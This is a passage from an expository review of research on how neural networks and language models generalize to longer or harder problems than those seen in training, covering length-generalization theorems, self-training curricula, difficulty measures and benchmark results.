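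In 2025, Xinting Huang and colleagues proved part of the conjecture using a related language called C-RASP, whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. For example, a program can check that brackets balance and never nest more than four deep by testing whether the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 throughout and ends at 0. The theorem guarantees length generalization for tasks that such programs can solve, but only for an idealised learner, and it doesn't give the training length required.

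Izzo and colleagues calculated training lengths that are long enough for some transformers with one or two layers to generalize to longer inputs. Their proof replaces each long input with a short one. For example, suppose a network's output depends only on the proportions of 0s, 1s and 2s in a string. A string of a million symbols with proportions of 50%, 30% and 20% then gives the same output as a string of ten symbols with those proportions. If the trained network matches the true function on all short strings, it must also match on the long ones.

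Most networks need longer stand-ins, because the stand-ins have to preserve more than three proportions. For one-layer networks, the main term in the bound on training length is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε quadruples that term. If the answer depends on positions in a repeating cycle, doubling the cycle's length multiplies the term by 128. The bound is an upper limit on the length needed, so shorter strings may be enough. In experiments, the error levelled off as test strings got longer, and it did so at a lower value when the training strings were longer.

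### No general formula for the training length

For any limit on the size of C-RASP programs, some finite training length is enough to tell all the programs within that limit apart. But Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size limit, even for just the programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. Chen, Ma and Li had found the same obstacle for context-free grammars.

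The proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose an algorithm could compute a sufficient length N. Anyone could then check whether two programs always agree by running both on every string up to length N.
2. In particular, they could compare a program with one that rejects everything, and so find out whether the first program accepts any string at all.
3. C-RASP programs can encode polynomial equations. To represent x · y = z, a program accepts strings that start with n copies of one letter, followed by m blocks that each contain n copies of another. The second letter then appears n · m times. By comparing running counts, the program can check that the blocks have equal length.
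4. The algorithm would therefore reveal whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this.

The result applies to transformers that don't round numbers inside the attention mechanism. If they round there too, a sufficient training length exists, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network, and some tasks require that length. For example, a one-layer transformer with 16-bit numbers can learn to accept strings with at least 2^16 = 65,536 copies of the letter a. Every shorter string is labeled "no", so training data with only shorter strings fits a rule that always outputs "no" equally well.

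### A few long examples or many short ones

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied how the length of the training strings trades off against their number, again for transformers that round everywhere. One of their tasks is to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. The chance of this is about three in a million in a random string of 15 letters, but about 78% in a random string of 60. A developer would therefore need hundreds of thousands of 15-letter strings to expect one positive example, but only one or two 60-letter strings.

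Their general bound has the form

error on longer strings ≤ constant / (N · a(K)),

where N is the number of random training strings and K their maximum length. The quantity a(K) is a lower limit on the chance that a string is long enough to reveal all the behaviour that matters. It is zero if K is below a threshold C, which depends on the networks. No number of strings then gives a guarantee. Just above C, a small increase in length can do as much as an enormous increase in number. Once most strings are informative, extra length adds little.

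Experiments with ordinary training showed the same pattern. With the total amount of text fixed, training on fewer, longer strings often improved results on strings five times as long as the training strings. But the bound assumes an idealised learner, and its constants are too large to give useful numbers for real networks.

Older experiments on arithmetic are consistent with this. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit addition, couldn't add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30-digit numbers had some success with 60-digit ones, but more data made little difference beyond a certain point. This is an obstacle for developers who have plenty of labels for short problems but none for long ones.

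### Extending the range in stages

One response is to have the model produce its own training answers for longer problems. For example, a developer trains it on problems of up to 10 digits, then has it answer 11-digit problems, where it should still be fairly accurate. The developer filters out answers that look wrong, retrains the model on the rest, and moves on to 12 digits. Izzo and colleagues list Lee and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, among training methods that aim to improve length generalization on arithmetic.

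Without a filter, errors can compound from stage to stage just as they do from step to step. If each stage corrupts 1% of the remaining correct answers and the next stage learns those errors, about 40% of answers are still correct after the 90 stages needed to go from 10 to 100 digits. A filter can prevent most of this. Suppose the model gets 90% of the new problems right, and the filter keeps every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. The share of wrong labels in the new training data then falls from 10% to about 0.6%.

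The filter matters most for problems that people can't check. A program can verify a sum or a path through a maze. When no such check exists, the developer might keep only the answers on which several models agree, but this lets through any mistake the models share.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, assume that an outside check rejects every wrong answer. The training data then contain no errors, but a weak model produces few correct answers to learn from. Let x be the model's current accuracy and n the number of questions per round. Leaving out two small corrections, they prove that with high probability

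next accuracy ≥ 1 − k/√x,

where k is proportional to 1/√n. The number of correct answers is about nx, and the error after retraining shrinks with the square root of that number.

With k = 0.2, a model that starts at 50% accuracy is guaranteed 72% after one round, 76% after two and 77% after three, where the guarantee levels off. A model that starts at 4% gets no guarantee, because the formula gives 0. The guaranteed accuracy rises only if the model starts between about 4.4% and 77%. With four times as many questions, k falls to 0.1 and the range widens to between 1% and 89%. If k is above 0.385, the guaranteed accuracy doesn't rise from any starting accuracy.

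These guarantees set a minimum, so a model can do better, but experiments with language models followed a similar pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B improved from 27.5% to 30.7% over three rounds of 2,400 questions each. With 600 questions per round, it fell to 23.5%. Llama-3.2-1B, which started at 3%, did not improve. On an easier set of problems, Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7%.

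Liu and colleagues also compared moving from easy to hard questions with using the same mixture in every round. Their theory favours moving from easy to hard if there are enough questions and the gaps in difficulty are moderate. The order hardly matters when the gaps are very small, and when they are too large, the model gets too few of the next questions right to learn from them. It must also be clear how much harder each level is than the last, and this difference must not change much as the model improves.

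On artificial shortest-path problems, the staged order began to do better at around 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round. On ten types of mathematics problem with ready-made easy, medium and hard levels, training on one level per round did better than the mixture on six and worse on four, ranging from 10.6 percentage points better to 6.6 worse. A program could check the answers at all three levels, so these experiments don't show what happens when the problems become too hard to check.

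## How language models trained on easy problems perform on hard ones

A harder maze or sum takes more steps to solve. Exam questions have no such obvious measure of difficulty, so researchers who study language models have to choose one. They also have to choose what to compare the trained model with, and these two choices explain much of the disagreement between their results.

### Ten easy examples in a prompt

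In 2024, Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways. Six came from people or from the text itself, such as a question's school grade, an expert's rating or the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how poorly smaller models predicted the answer. The main model, Llama-2-70B, received either up to ten solved questions in its prompt or training on 160 questions. They then computed

share recovered = (E − U) / (H − U).

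E, H and U are accuracies on hard test questions with easy examples, hard examples and no examples, respectively. If E is 58%, H is 60% and U is 50%, easy examples give 80% of the improvement that hard examples give. The table shows some of the prompting results, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
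| MMLU (science and mathematics) | high school | college | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Only the ARC result in this table is precise. The StrategyQA result is consistent both with easy examples being useless and with their being better than hard ones. The intervals are wide partly because the ratio's denominator can be small. On the MMLU questions as a whole, ten examples raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%, so an error of a few points changes the ratio a lot.

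Ten examples can hardly teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, and do so about equally well whatever their difficulty. A college question far outside the range of the examples in the prompt may still be well within the range of the pretraining text, which includes much harder material. Hase and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the pretraining text contained the test questions.

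The benefit shrank as the gap widened. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gain and third-grade examples 57%.

Easy data can still be the better choice if the labels on hard data are unreliable. In one experiment, Hase and colleagues assumed that people mislabel college questions twice as often as high-school ones. Once 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong, training on high-school questions gave higher accuracy on college questions than training on college questions did.

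### Training an evaluator on easy problems

Checking a solution is often easier than writing one, so a model that checks might extrapolate better than a model that writes. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and used only those problems to train one model to write solutions and another, the evaluator, to judge whether each step was correct.

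The evaluator can help without further training. The first model writes many solutions to a problem, the evaluator scores each one, and the system picks the final answer whose solutions have the highest total score. With 1,024 solutions per problem, two 34-billion-parameter models used together this way got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right, while majority voting among 256 solutions reached at most 46%. The evaluator's advantage over majority voting was larger on the harder problems.

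Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator's scores as rewards for further training, which included the hard questions but not their answers. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model, which was first trained on one of two sets of easy solutions.

| Easy solutions | Stage | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | before | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| PRM800K | after | 45.4% | 14.9% |
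| MetaMath | before | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath | after | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The second model scored 34.0% overall, compared with 33.0% for an earlier system trained on all five levels, but most of the improvement was on easy problems. The test has about 262 hard problems, so the gains on them are roughly seven more correct answers in the first case and three in the second. With a different training algorithm, adding the hard problems lowered accuracy on them from 16.0% to 10.7%.

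The results for choosing among solutions are therefore more convincing than those for further training. Choosing among solutions also helped in programming. Using an evaluator trained on introductory tasks to choose among 16 programs raised the share of interview-level tasks solved from 6.0% to 10.7%, and the share of competition tasks solved from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100.

### Measuring difficulty from thousands of models

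All of these results depend on human ideas of difficulty, apart from the one model-based measure of Hase and colleagues. Kordi and colleagues instead estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, using item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing. The version they used gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

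1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A model with ability 1 answers a question of difficulty 0 correctly 73% of the time, and a question of difficulty 3 only 12% of the time. Fitting the formula means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain the recorded answers. If every model has answered every question, the fitted difficulties rank questions by how few models got them right.

Kordi and colleagues took the models' answers from a public leaderboard. Their six main datasets contain between 756 and 12,032 questions, each with answers from 4,354 to 5,870 models. The difficulty ranking of the questions barely changed when they used only a quarter of the models. Newer models not used in the estimates also did worse on questions with higher estimated difficulty.

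They then compared this order with the human measures. A rank correlation of 1 means that the questions fall in the same order on both measures, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Human measure | Dataset | Correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Question length | BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.42 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
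| Answer length | MuSR (long stories) | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

The first two are the highest that Kordi and colleagues found, and most of the others are close to zero. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest tenth of ARC, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams is in the easiest tenth.

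People and models may still find the same questions hard, despite the low correlations. Answer length is a crude measure of difficulty for people too. The MATH questions were also all from level 5, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to weaken any correlation.

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, had earlier compared IRT difficulty with people's direct judgments. They showed 50 participants pairs of questions and asked which was harder. The majority view agreed well with the IRT order, especially on GSM8K. Many participants found the science and common-sense questions difficult to rank, so for some subjects there may be no clear human order for the models to match.

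### Training on one difficulty group at a time

In their main experiment, Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset by IRT difficulty and divided it into ten equal groups. They trained a model on the questions and answers of one group, tested it on the other nine, and repeated this for every group. They did this with seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each test group, they subtracted the model's accuracy before this training from its accuracy afterward.

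The largest gains were usually on groups next to the training group in difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with harder questions, Qwen2.5-14B improved on nearby groups after training on the easiest one, but the benefit faded quickly from the sixth group onwards. When the difficulty gap was large, accuracy could fall below that of the untrained model. On BBH, training on the hardest groups also made the model worse at easy questions.

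The results also varied by dataset. Training had almost no effect on ARC performance. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across difficulty levels, but the Llama models mostly didn't. Larger models were more accurate but didn't transfer better.

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated transfer because human difficulty labels group together questions that are easy and hard for models, and because two or three difficulty levels are too coarse to show the effect of a large gap. Both explanations are plausible, but the starting models also differed. Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. On GSM8K, it got 5% right without examples and 56% with eight. Kordi and colleagues used models that developers had already trained to answer questions, so these models had much less unused ability for easy examples to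 bring out.

Whether easy training appears to work also depends on the baseline. Suppose a model scores 60% on hard questions before training, 55% after training on easy ones and 55% after training on hard ones. By Kordi and colleagues' measure, easy training has failed, but it did no worse than hard training, so the training method may be at fault. The method was at fault at least once in their study, when training on the solutions supplied with MATH made every model worse. Where possible, they replaced those solutions with correct ones that the models had written. The hardest questions probably kept more of the original solutions, so the groups may differ in solution style as well as difficulty.

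The tests also cut off answers after 256 tokens, which could penalize a model that had learned to write longer solutions, particularly on hard mathematics.

Ding and colleagues' experiment controls better for damage from training. They divided questions into seven difficulty groups and compared training on each group with training on a random mixture of the same size. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo for two sets of mathematics problems and a small GPT-2 model for chess puzzles. In all three cases, training helped most when the test questions were similar in difficulty to the training questions, though the benefit extended over a wider range for chess. For both sets of mathematics problems, training on the hardest questions was much worse than training on the mixture.

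Two independent studies therefore agree that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty grows. But the groups may differ in more than difficulty. BBH contains many kinds of puzzle, and its easiest group may contain mostly different kinds from its hardest. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such changes can matter even when the underlying problem is the same.

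The task was to find the shortest time needed to finish a job when some of its steps can overlap. Each problem appeared as ordinary text, as a graph and as computer code. Models that learned to solve the graph or code versions often did no better on the text versions, although the same procedure solves all three. The models still needed some training on text. A small Qwen model scored 78% on text problems after 40 training steps on graphs followed by 40 on text, compared with 70% after 80 steps on text alone. A failure to transfer from easy to hard questions could likewise come from a change in wording or subject.

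### Reinforcement learning gives mixed results

Kordi and colleagues trained models to imitate given solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own solutions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Several recent studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. With five attempts per question, this happens about 77% of the time for a model that is right 95% of the time, but only 6% of the time for a model that is right half the time.

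Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, use this to explain why training on hard questions worked better in their experiments. They measured a question's difficulty by how often the model failed it before training. Training on the hardest tenth improved performance by up to 47%, compared with 3–15% for easy questions. Only the models trained on hard questions made meaningful gains on a recent mathematics competition. *Chart-RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions about charts. Training on hard tasks raised scores on two benchmarks from about 35 and 36 to about 41, while training on easy tasks lowered both slightly.

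Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion, but their detailed results are less clear. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort mathematics problems into five levels, from applying a basic formula (level 1) to reasoning from axioms (level 5). They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on one level at a time. The table shows accuracy on level 5 problems in two test sets. Set A consists of the level 5 training problems, so the last row of the set A columns partly measures memory. Set B was separate from the training data.

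| Training level | 3B, set A | 3B, set B | 7B, set A | 7B, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 22.5% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 32.5% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 40.0% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 47.5% | 64.0% | 52.5% |

On set B, training on level 3 doubled the smaller model's accuracy on level 5, almost matching the result of training on level 5 itself. On set A, the same kind of training lowered it. Scores on set B move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 problems per level. The rise from 22.5% to 32.5% would therefore be only four more correct answers. Chen and colleagues also selected the version of each model that scored highest on set B overall. These results are too noisy to show whether upward transfer works.

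*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports a more favourable result for training on easy problems. It takes problems so hard that the model fails every attempt and gets no reward to learn from, rewrites them in easier forms, and raises the difficulty as the model improves. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods.

This doesn't contradict Pikus and colleagues, because "easy" means something different in each study. The model could already mostly answer their easy questions, so it had little left to learn from them. *Cog-DRIFT* uses easier versions of the problems the model needs to solve, and these are still hard enough to be useful. Neither study covers problems that are easy for people but hard for the model, such as the rolling ball. Both also rely on checked answers to hard problems, which a developer who can label only easy ones doesn't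 have.

Even when training on easy problems clearly improves performance on hard ones, the gain might not come from anything specific to the easy problems. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and programming scores nearly as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics with checked answers. To show that training on easy mathematics specifically helps with hard mathematics, an experiment would need a comparison group trained on something unrelated.

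### What solved research problems show about transfer

AI models now solve research problems that people had failed to solve. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone yet understood any of the proofs. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof comes with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

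Proofs of open problems can't have been in the training data, so these models did more than recall answers, though Hase and colleagues couldn't establish the same for their models. Whether these models went from easy problems to hard ones depends on how hard their training problems were. We can't tell this from the published proofs, because a model could write the same proof after training on easy problems or hard ones. Suppose a model solves a problem with a difficulty of 90 out of 100. If its training problems went up to 88, it has taken a small step, like the one between neighbouring groups in Kordi and colleagues' experiment. If they stopped at 30, it has extrapolated a long way.

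The smaller step is quite possible in mathematics because Lean can check a proof however hard the theorem is. A developer can therefore reward correct proofs of very hard statements without human labels. A model could also move up to harder problems in stages, as in the self-training methods described earlier, with a reliable check at each stage.

Knowing how long a problem has stayed open is a poor substitute for knowing the training data. A long-open problem is hard for people, but Kordi and colleagues' comparisons suggest that human difficulty can be a weak guide to how far a problem is from what a model can already do.

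A proof checker also makes rare successes useful. If a model finds a correct proof once in a thousand independent attempts, ten thousand attempts will almost certainly include one, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, a model with the same success rate would be wrong 99.9% of the time, and nobody could pick out the right answers. A test of easy-to-hard generalization would have to limit the difficulty of the training problems, including those in the pretraining data, and count failures on harder problems as well as successes.

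## Which kinds of difficulty the assumptions cover

A shortest-path problem becomes harder if its edges get longer or if the route needs more of them. A network can handle longer edges but fail on routes with more edges, so the source of the difficulty matters.

Suppose a network has been trained to find shortest paths in graphs of 20 to 40 nodes, with edge lengths from 1 to 5 and routes of at most three edges, or hops. The table shows five ways to make that task harder, and does the same for a school problem: "Pens cost £3 each. What do 4 pens cost?"

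| Kind of difficulty | Shortest paths | School problem |
|---|---|---|
| Larger quantities | Edge lengths up to 50 | 4,000 pens |
| More items | 1,000 nodes, but still at most three hops | A list of twelve products |
| More steps | Routes of 60 hops | Ten purchases, each using half the change from the last |
| New combination of known parts | A type of graph and a pattern of edge lengths that never occurred together | A percentage discount on a price in foreign currency, after practice on each separately |
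| New operation | The longest route that visits no node twice | The number of ways to spend exactly £20 on pens at £3 and pads at £5 |

The answer to the last school question is two, because the purchase can be either five pens and one pad or four pads. Finding that answer requires searching through the possible purchases, not just multiplying prices.

Finding the longest route also takes more than a small change to the Bellman–Ford algorithm. In a triangle whose edges have length 1, the longest route between two nodes that visits no node twice has length 2. If the algorithm takes a maximum instead of a minimum, it keeps going round the triangle, and its answer after k rounds is k. To avoid this, it must keep track of which nodes each route has visited. The problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. On a tree, only one route between two nodes visits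 no node twice, so the longest and shortest routes are the same, and a training set of trees would not distinguish the two tasks.

The kind of difficulty can depend on how the network receives the problem. If it receives the number of pens as a numerical value, raising the number to 4,000 makes that value larger. A language model reads the number as digits, so the same change makes the text longer and may add steps to the calculation.

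### The assumptions against the shortest-path task

In the next table, "applies" means that a theorem covers the change without extra conditions, and "if" introduces an extra condition. "Silent" means that the theorems on that assumption neither guarantee success nor rule it out.

| Assumption | Heavier edges | More nodes | More hops | Unseen pairing | Longest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line continuation | If the target is linear and training covers every direction | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
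| Inputs that make the target linear | If the map and model are right for these graphs too | Same condition | Same condition | Same condition | Only if the map does the search |
| Architecture that matches Bellman–Ford, with a proven training set | Applies, with rescaling for very long edges | Applies | If the error per run is tiny | Applies | Silent |
| Low rank over pairs | If anchors and differences have low rank and cover the change | Silent | Silent | If the table has low rank and the known corner has the same rank | Silent |
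| Repetition of one step | Silent | Silent | If training covers every situation the step meets | Silent | Silent |

The theorem doesn't cover shortest-path problems with longer edges than those in training. It requires a linear target, but the shortest distance stops being linear in the edge lengths wherever a different route becomes the shortest. It also requires training data in every direction, which is impossible even with only one route because edge lengths are never negative. Straight-line continuation still seems to suit longer edges, since multiplying every edge length by ten multiplies every shortest distance by ten. Xu and colleagues' GNNs handled edges twice as long as those in training, so networks can extrapolate in practice even where the theorem doesn't apply.

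Every cell in the second row has a condition because a correct feature map guarantees success on any test distribution. The condition becomes harder to meet from left to right. For heavier edges, it may be enough to divide all lengths by a constant and multiply the answer by the same constant. For the longest route, a map could list the length of every route that visits no node twice, so that the model only has to select the largest, but a complete graph of 20 nodes has about 17 quadrillion such routes between any two nodes.

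Nerem and colleagues proved a guarantee for shortest paths that covers K hops per run, with a proportional error of at most δ. Longer routes need several runs, each starting from the slightly wrong distances produced by the last. A correct Bellman–Ford update can't enlarge a proportional error, because it only adds non-negative lengths and takes a minimum. After R runs, the output therefore lies between (1 − δ)^R and (1 + δ)^R times the true distance. A two-hop network needs 30 runs for 60 hops. With δ = 0.1%, the error is then at most about 3%, but with δ = 8%, which the theorem's conditions can allow, the upper bound is about ten times the true distance.

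In practice, errors grew much less than this when training included a penalty on the weights. On graphs of 1,000 nodes, the average error after three runs was 0.41%, barely more than after one. Without the penalty, it was 9.5%, about five times the error after one run.

The low-rank assumption can fail on an unseen pairing even when the parts are familiar. Suppose every town has two local roads, joined end to end, between A and B, and some towns also have a bypass. At night every road takes one minute. At rush hour each local road takes two minutes and the bypass takes nine. The table shows the fastest time from A to B.

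| | Night | Rush hour |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass | 2 | 4 |
| Bypass | 1 | ? |

A rank-one model predicts 2 for the missing entry and an additive model predicts 3. The true answer is 4, because drivers avoid the bypass during rush hour. A GNN that has learned Bellman–Ford predicts 4, because its input includes the time for each road and it doesn't need the labels "bypass" and "rush hour".

For the repeated step, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, prove a bound that makes the condition precise. Let ε be a model's average error on single training steps. For each situation that can arise in a task of T steps, take the expected number of times it arises in a run without mistakes and divide by its probability in the training data. If C is the largest of these ratios, then

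chance of a wrong final answer ≤ C · ε.

C is a density ratio, like the one for the courier's parcels, but added up over all the steps. It is at least T, so with 60 steps and an error of 0.1% per step, the bound is at best 6%. If some situation is ten times as common in the long tasks as in training, the bound rises to 60%. If a situation in the long tasks never occurs in training, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

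The school problem fits several of the assumptions if a network receives the price and the number of pens as two quantities. The cost is their product, so taking logarithms makes the relationship linear, and a matrix of costs by price and number has rank one. But a language model receives a sentence, and none of the guarantees in the table covers a pretrained model reading ordinary text. The results on length generalization in transformers concern idealised learners and longer strings, so they are relevant at most to larger numbers and longer calculations. None of these results covers the question about spending exactly £20.

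### Why a difficulty score is not a coordinate

Problems with the same difficulty score can differ in every other respect. For example, a GNN with minimum aggregation and three rounds can handle edges much heavier than those in its training data, but it can't find any four-hop route, because the information doesn't reach the far node within three rounds. If heavier edges and longer routes result in the same score, we can't use the score to predict which change the network can handle.

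Some mathematics problems show the same thing. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, a benchmark of generated mathematics problems, grade polynomial equations by their highest power. Their training problems include cubics such as

−36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0,

which a solver can crack by trying fractions built from the factors of 240 and 36. The roots are 5, 3 and −4/9. One of the test problems is

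x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0.

The equation x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x = 4 has no rational solution. The substitution x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵, and the real root is x ≈ 0.196. Many other equations of degree five have whole-number roots and can be solved by the old method, even though they are exactly as hard as this one if difficulty is measured by the highest power.

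A curriculum experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence. It used puzzles in which a program must accept or reject strips of coloured tape, and the target task was to accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. After some basic puzzles, the model practised on one of two intermediate families, which were about equally hard for four language models. When it practised on puzzles about repeating colour patterns, it went on to near-complete mastery of the target. When it practised on puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits and tested whether the number was large enough, its success rate on the target stayed low.

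The researchers suggest that the first family helped because it also involved matching patterns. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and compared only two families. Whatever the reason, the two families had opposite effects despite similar difficulty scores. A problem that scores just above the training problems may only add one hop, or it may need a method that none of them required.

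### Tests that separate the kinds

OMEGA has 40 problem generators and three kinds of test. Exploratory problems use the same method as the training problems but are more complex, for example with larger quantities, more items or more steps. Compositional problems combine two skills that the model practised separately. Transformative problems look like the training problems, but the familiar method fails or becomes impractical. The main experiments train a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems per setting.

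On exploratory problems, training on complexity levels 1 and 2 usually raised accuracy at level 3, with a gain of 53 percentage points on logic puzzles but only 8 on geometry. The benefit faded at higher levels. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4. On compositional problems, accuracy improved little in most pairings, despite large gains on the separate skills. On transformative problems, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. The largest gain was 10 points, which the model achieved by applying the old method to variants simple enough for that method to work.

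DELTA, a 2025 follow-up in programming, found the same weakness on transformative problems but much better results on compositional ones. Sun, Cao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model passed all the checks on 70–85% of new problems at the training level, 50–75% one level up, 15–50% two levels up and fewer than 10% three levels up. It passed on 60–70% of problems that combined features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity. Its pass rate stayed near zero on special cases such as perfectly repeating trajectories.

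The two benchmarks probably give different results on compositions because the parts combine differently. A simulation can often handle gravity and the moving box in separate pieces of code, but finding the common divisor of two polynomials takes more than running two known procedures in turn. "New combination" is therefore a broad category, and how the parts interact matters, as it did with the bypass.

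Training on whole tasks helps with those interactions. He, Li and colleagues trained language models to carry out operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list. They trained some models on single operations and others on sequences of operations, using problems of length 5 to 10, and tested them on lengths up to 30. The first group improved on single operations but often made little progress on sequences. The second group improved on sequences and usually did as well as the first on single operations. The gap was largest when a task split into branches and merged them again. On these tasks, models trained on single operations were almost perfect at those operations but soon fell to near zero on the whole task. Even models trained on whole tasks improved only modestly when a test required a new skill.

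*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar gap. A model trained further on single functions reached 14.8% accuracy on unseen chains of four functions, while the same starting model trained further on chains of three reached 42.6%. A developer who can label only easy problems should therefore include some that combine several steps, even if the chains are short.

Other experiments separate changes that OMEGA groups together as "exploratory". In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained small networks that repeat one block of layers. In one task, the network had to fill in the missing operators so that an expression gave a stated value. Accuracy fell from 96.3% for values up to 101, the training range, to 71.2% for values from 102 to 201. In another, it had to predict a grid of cells after a given number of updates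 by a fixed rule. Accuracy was 66.1% inside the training range and averaged 65.8% outside it, in tests with up to ten extra updates or new starting grids. Accuracy fell less with extra steps than with larger values, though on the grid task it was already low inside the training range.

Another version of the arithmetic network, which differed only in which repetitions the training gradients passed through, scored 99.6% inside the training range and 17.9% outside it. A developer choosing by accuracy inside the training range would have picked this version.

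Adding items and adding steps can also have very different effects. Mohsenvand's general networks average over 99% on the official Bellman–Ford test with 64 nodes, where routes are short. On chain-shaped graphs of the same size, where routes are longer, a general network trained on eleven tasks scored 50.9% in a single training run. About half of the nodes in those graphs are unreachable and only have to point to themselves, so the network may have got almost none of the others right.

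Two more studies find that structure matters as well as length. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), very small transformers were nearly perfect on the kind of tree they had trained on, but did badly on longer inputs and even worse on trees with a different structure. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Given 32 attempts, a model trained on puzzles with three and four numbers solved nearly 70% of those with five and about 40% of those with six. Its success also depended on how the operations had to fit together.

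Nearly all of these models are small, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current systems can do. The differences in score between kinds of difficulty are more informative because they appear within the same model.

### Could pretraining already cover the hard problems?

These tests treat a problem as new if the latest round of training didn't include anything like it. But a language model's pretraining data is much broader and probably included textbook treatments of the longest-path problem, so the last column of the table might not contain an operation that is new to the model. More generally, pretraining may have given the model a representation in which the hard problems lie inside a range it already covers.

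The label "transformative" describes how a problem relates to the training set, and a pretrained model may already know the unusual method it requires. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) examined 100 of OMEGA's transformative problems with models of about 7 billion parameters. The starting model could already solve 42, and no version could solve 34, so only about 24 could show whether training had made a difference. A model can also lose a method during further training. On one set of transformative problems about matrices, OMEGA's model scored 70% before the extra training and 40% afterwards.

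But a model can succeed or fail on the same problem depending on how the problem is presented. When Aguilar and colleagues gave the pretrained forecasting model TimesFM the sine and cosine of x as extra inputs, its error on a continued sine wave fell from 8.9% to 1.0%, with no change to its weights. Anyone who claims that pretraining covers a type of problem therefore has to specify how the problem is presented to the model.

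Assuming that a model can sometimes solve each part of a problem is also much weaker than assuming that it can sometimes solve the whole. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) assumes that a pretrained model has some chance of reasoning correctly through a short block of steps. A long problem consists of many such blocks, and errors compound across them, so a model that gets each block right half the time would solve a 20-block problem about once in a million attempts.

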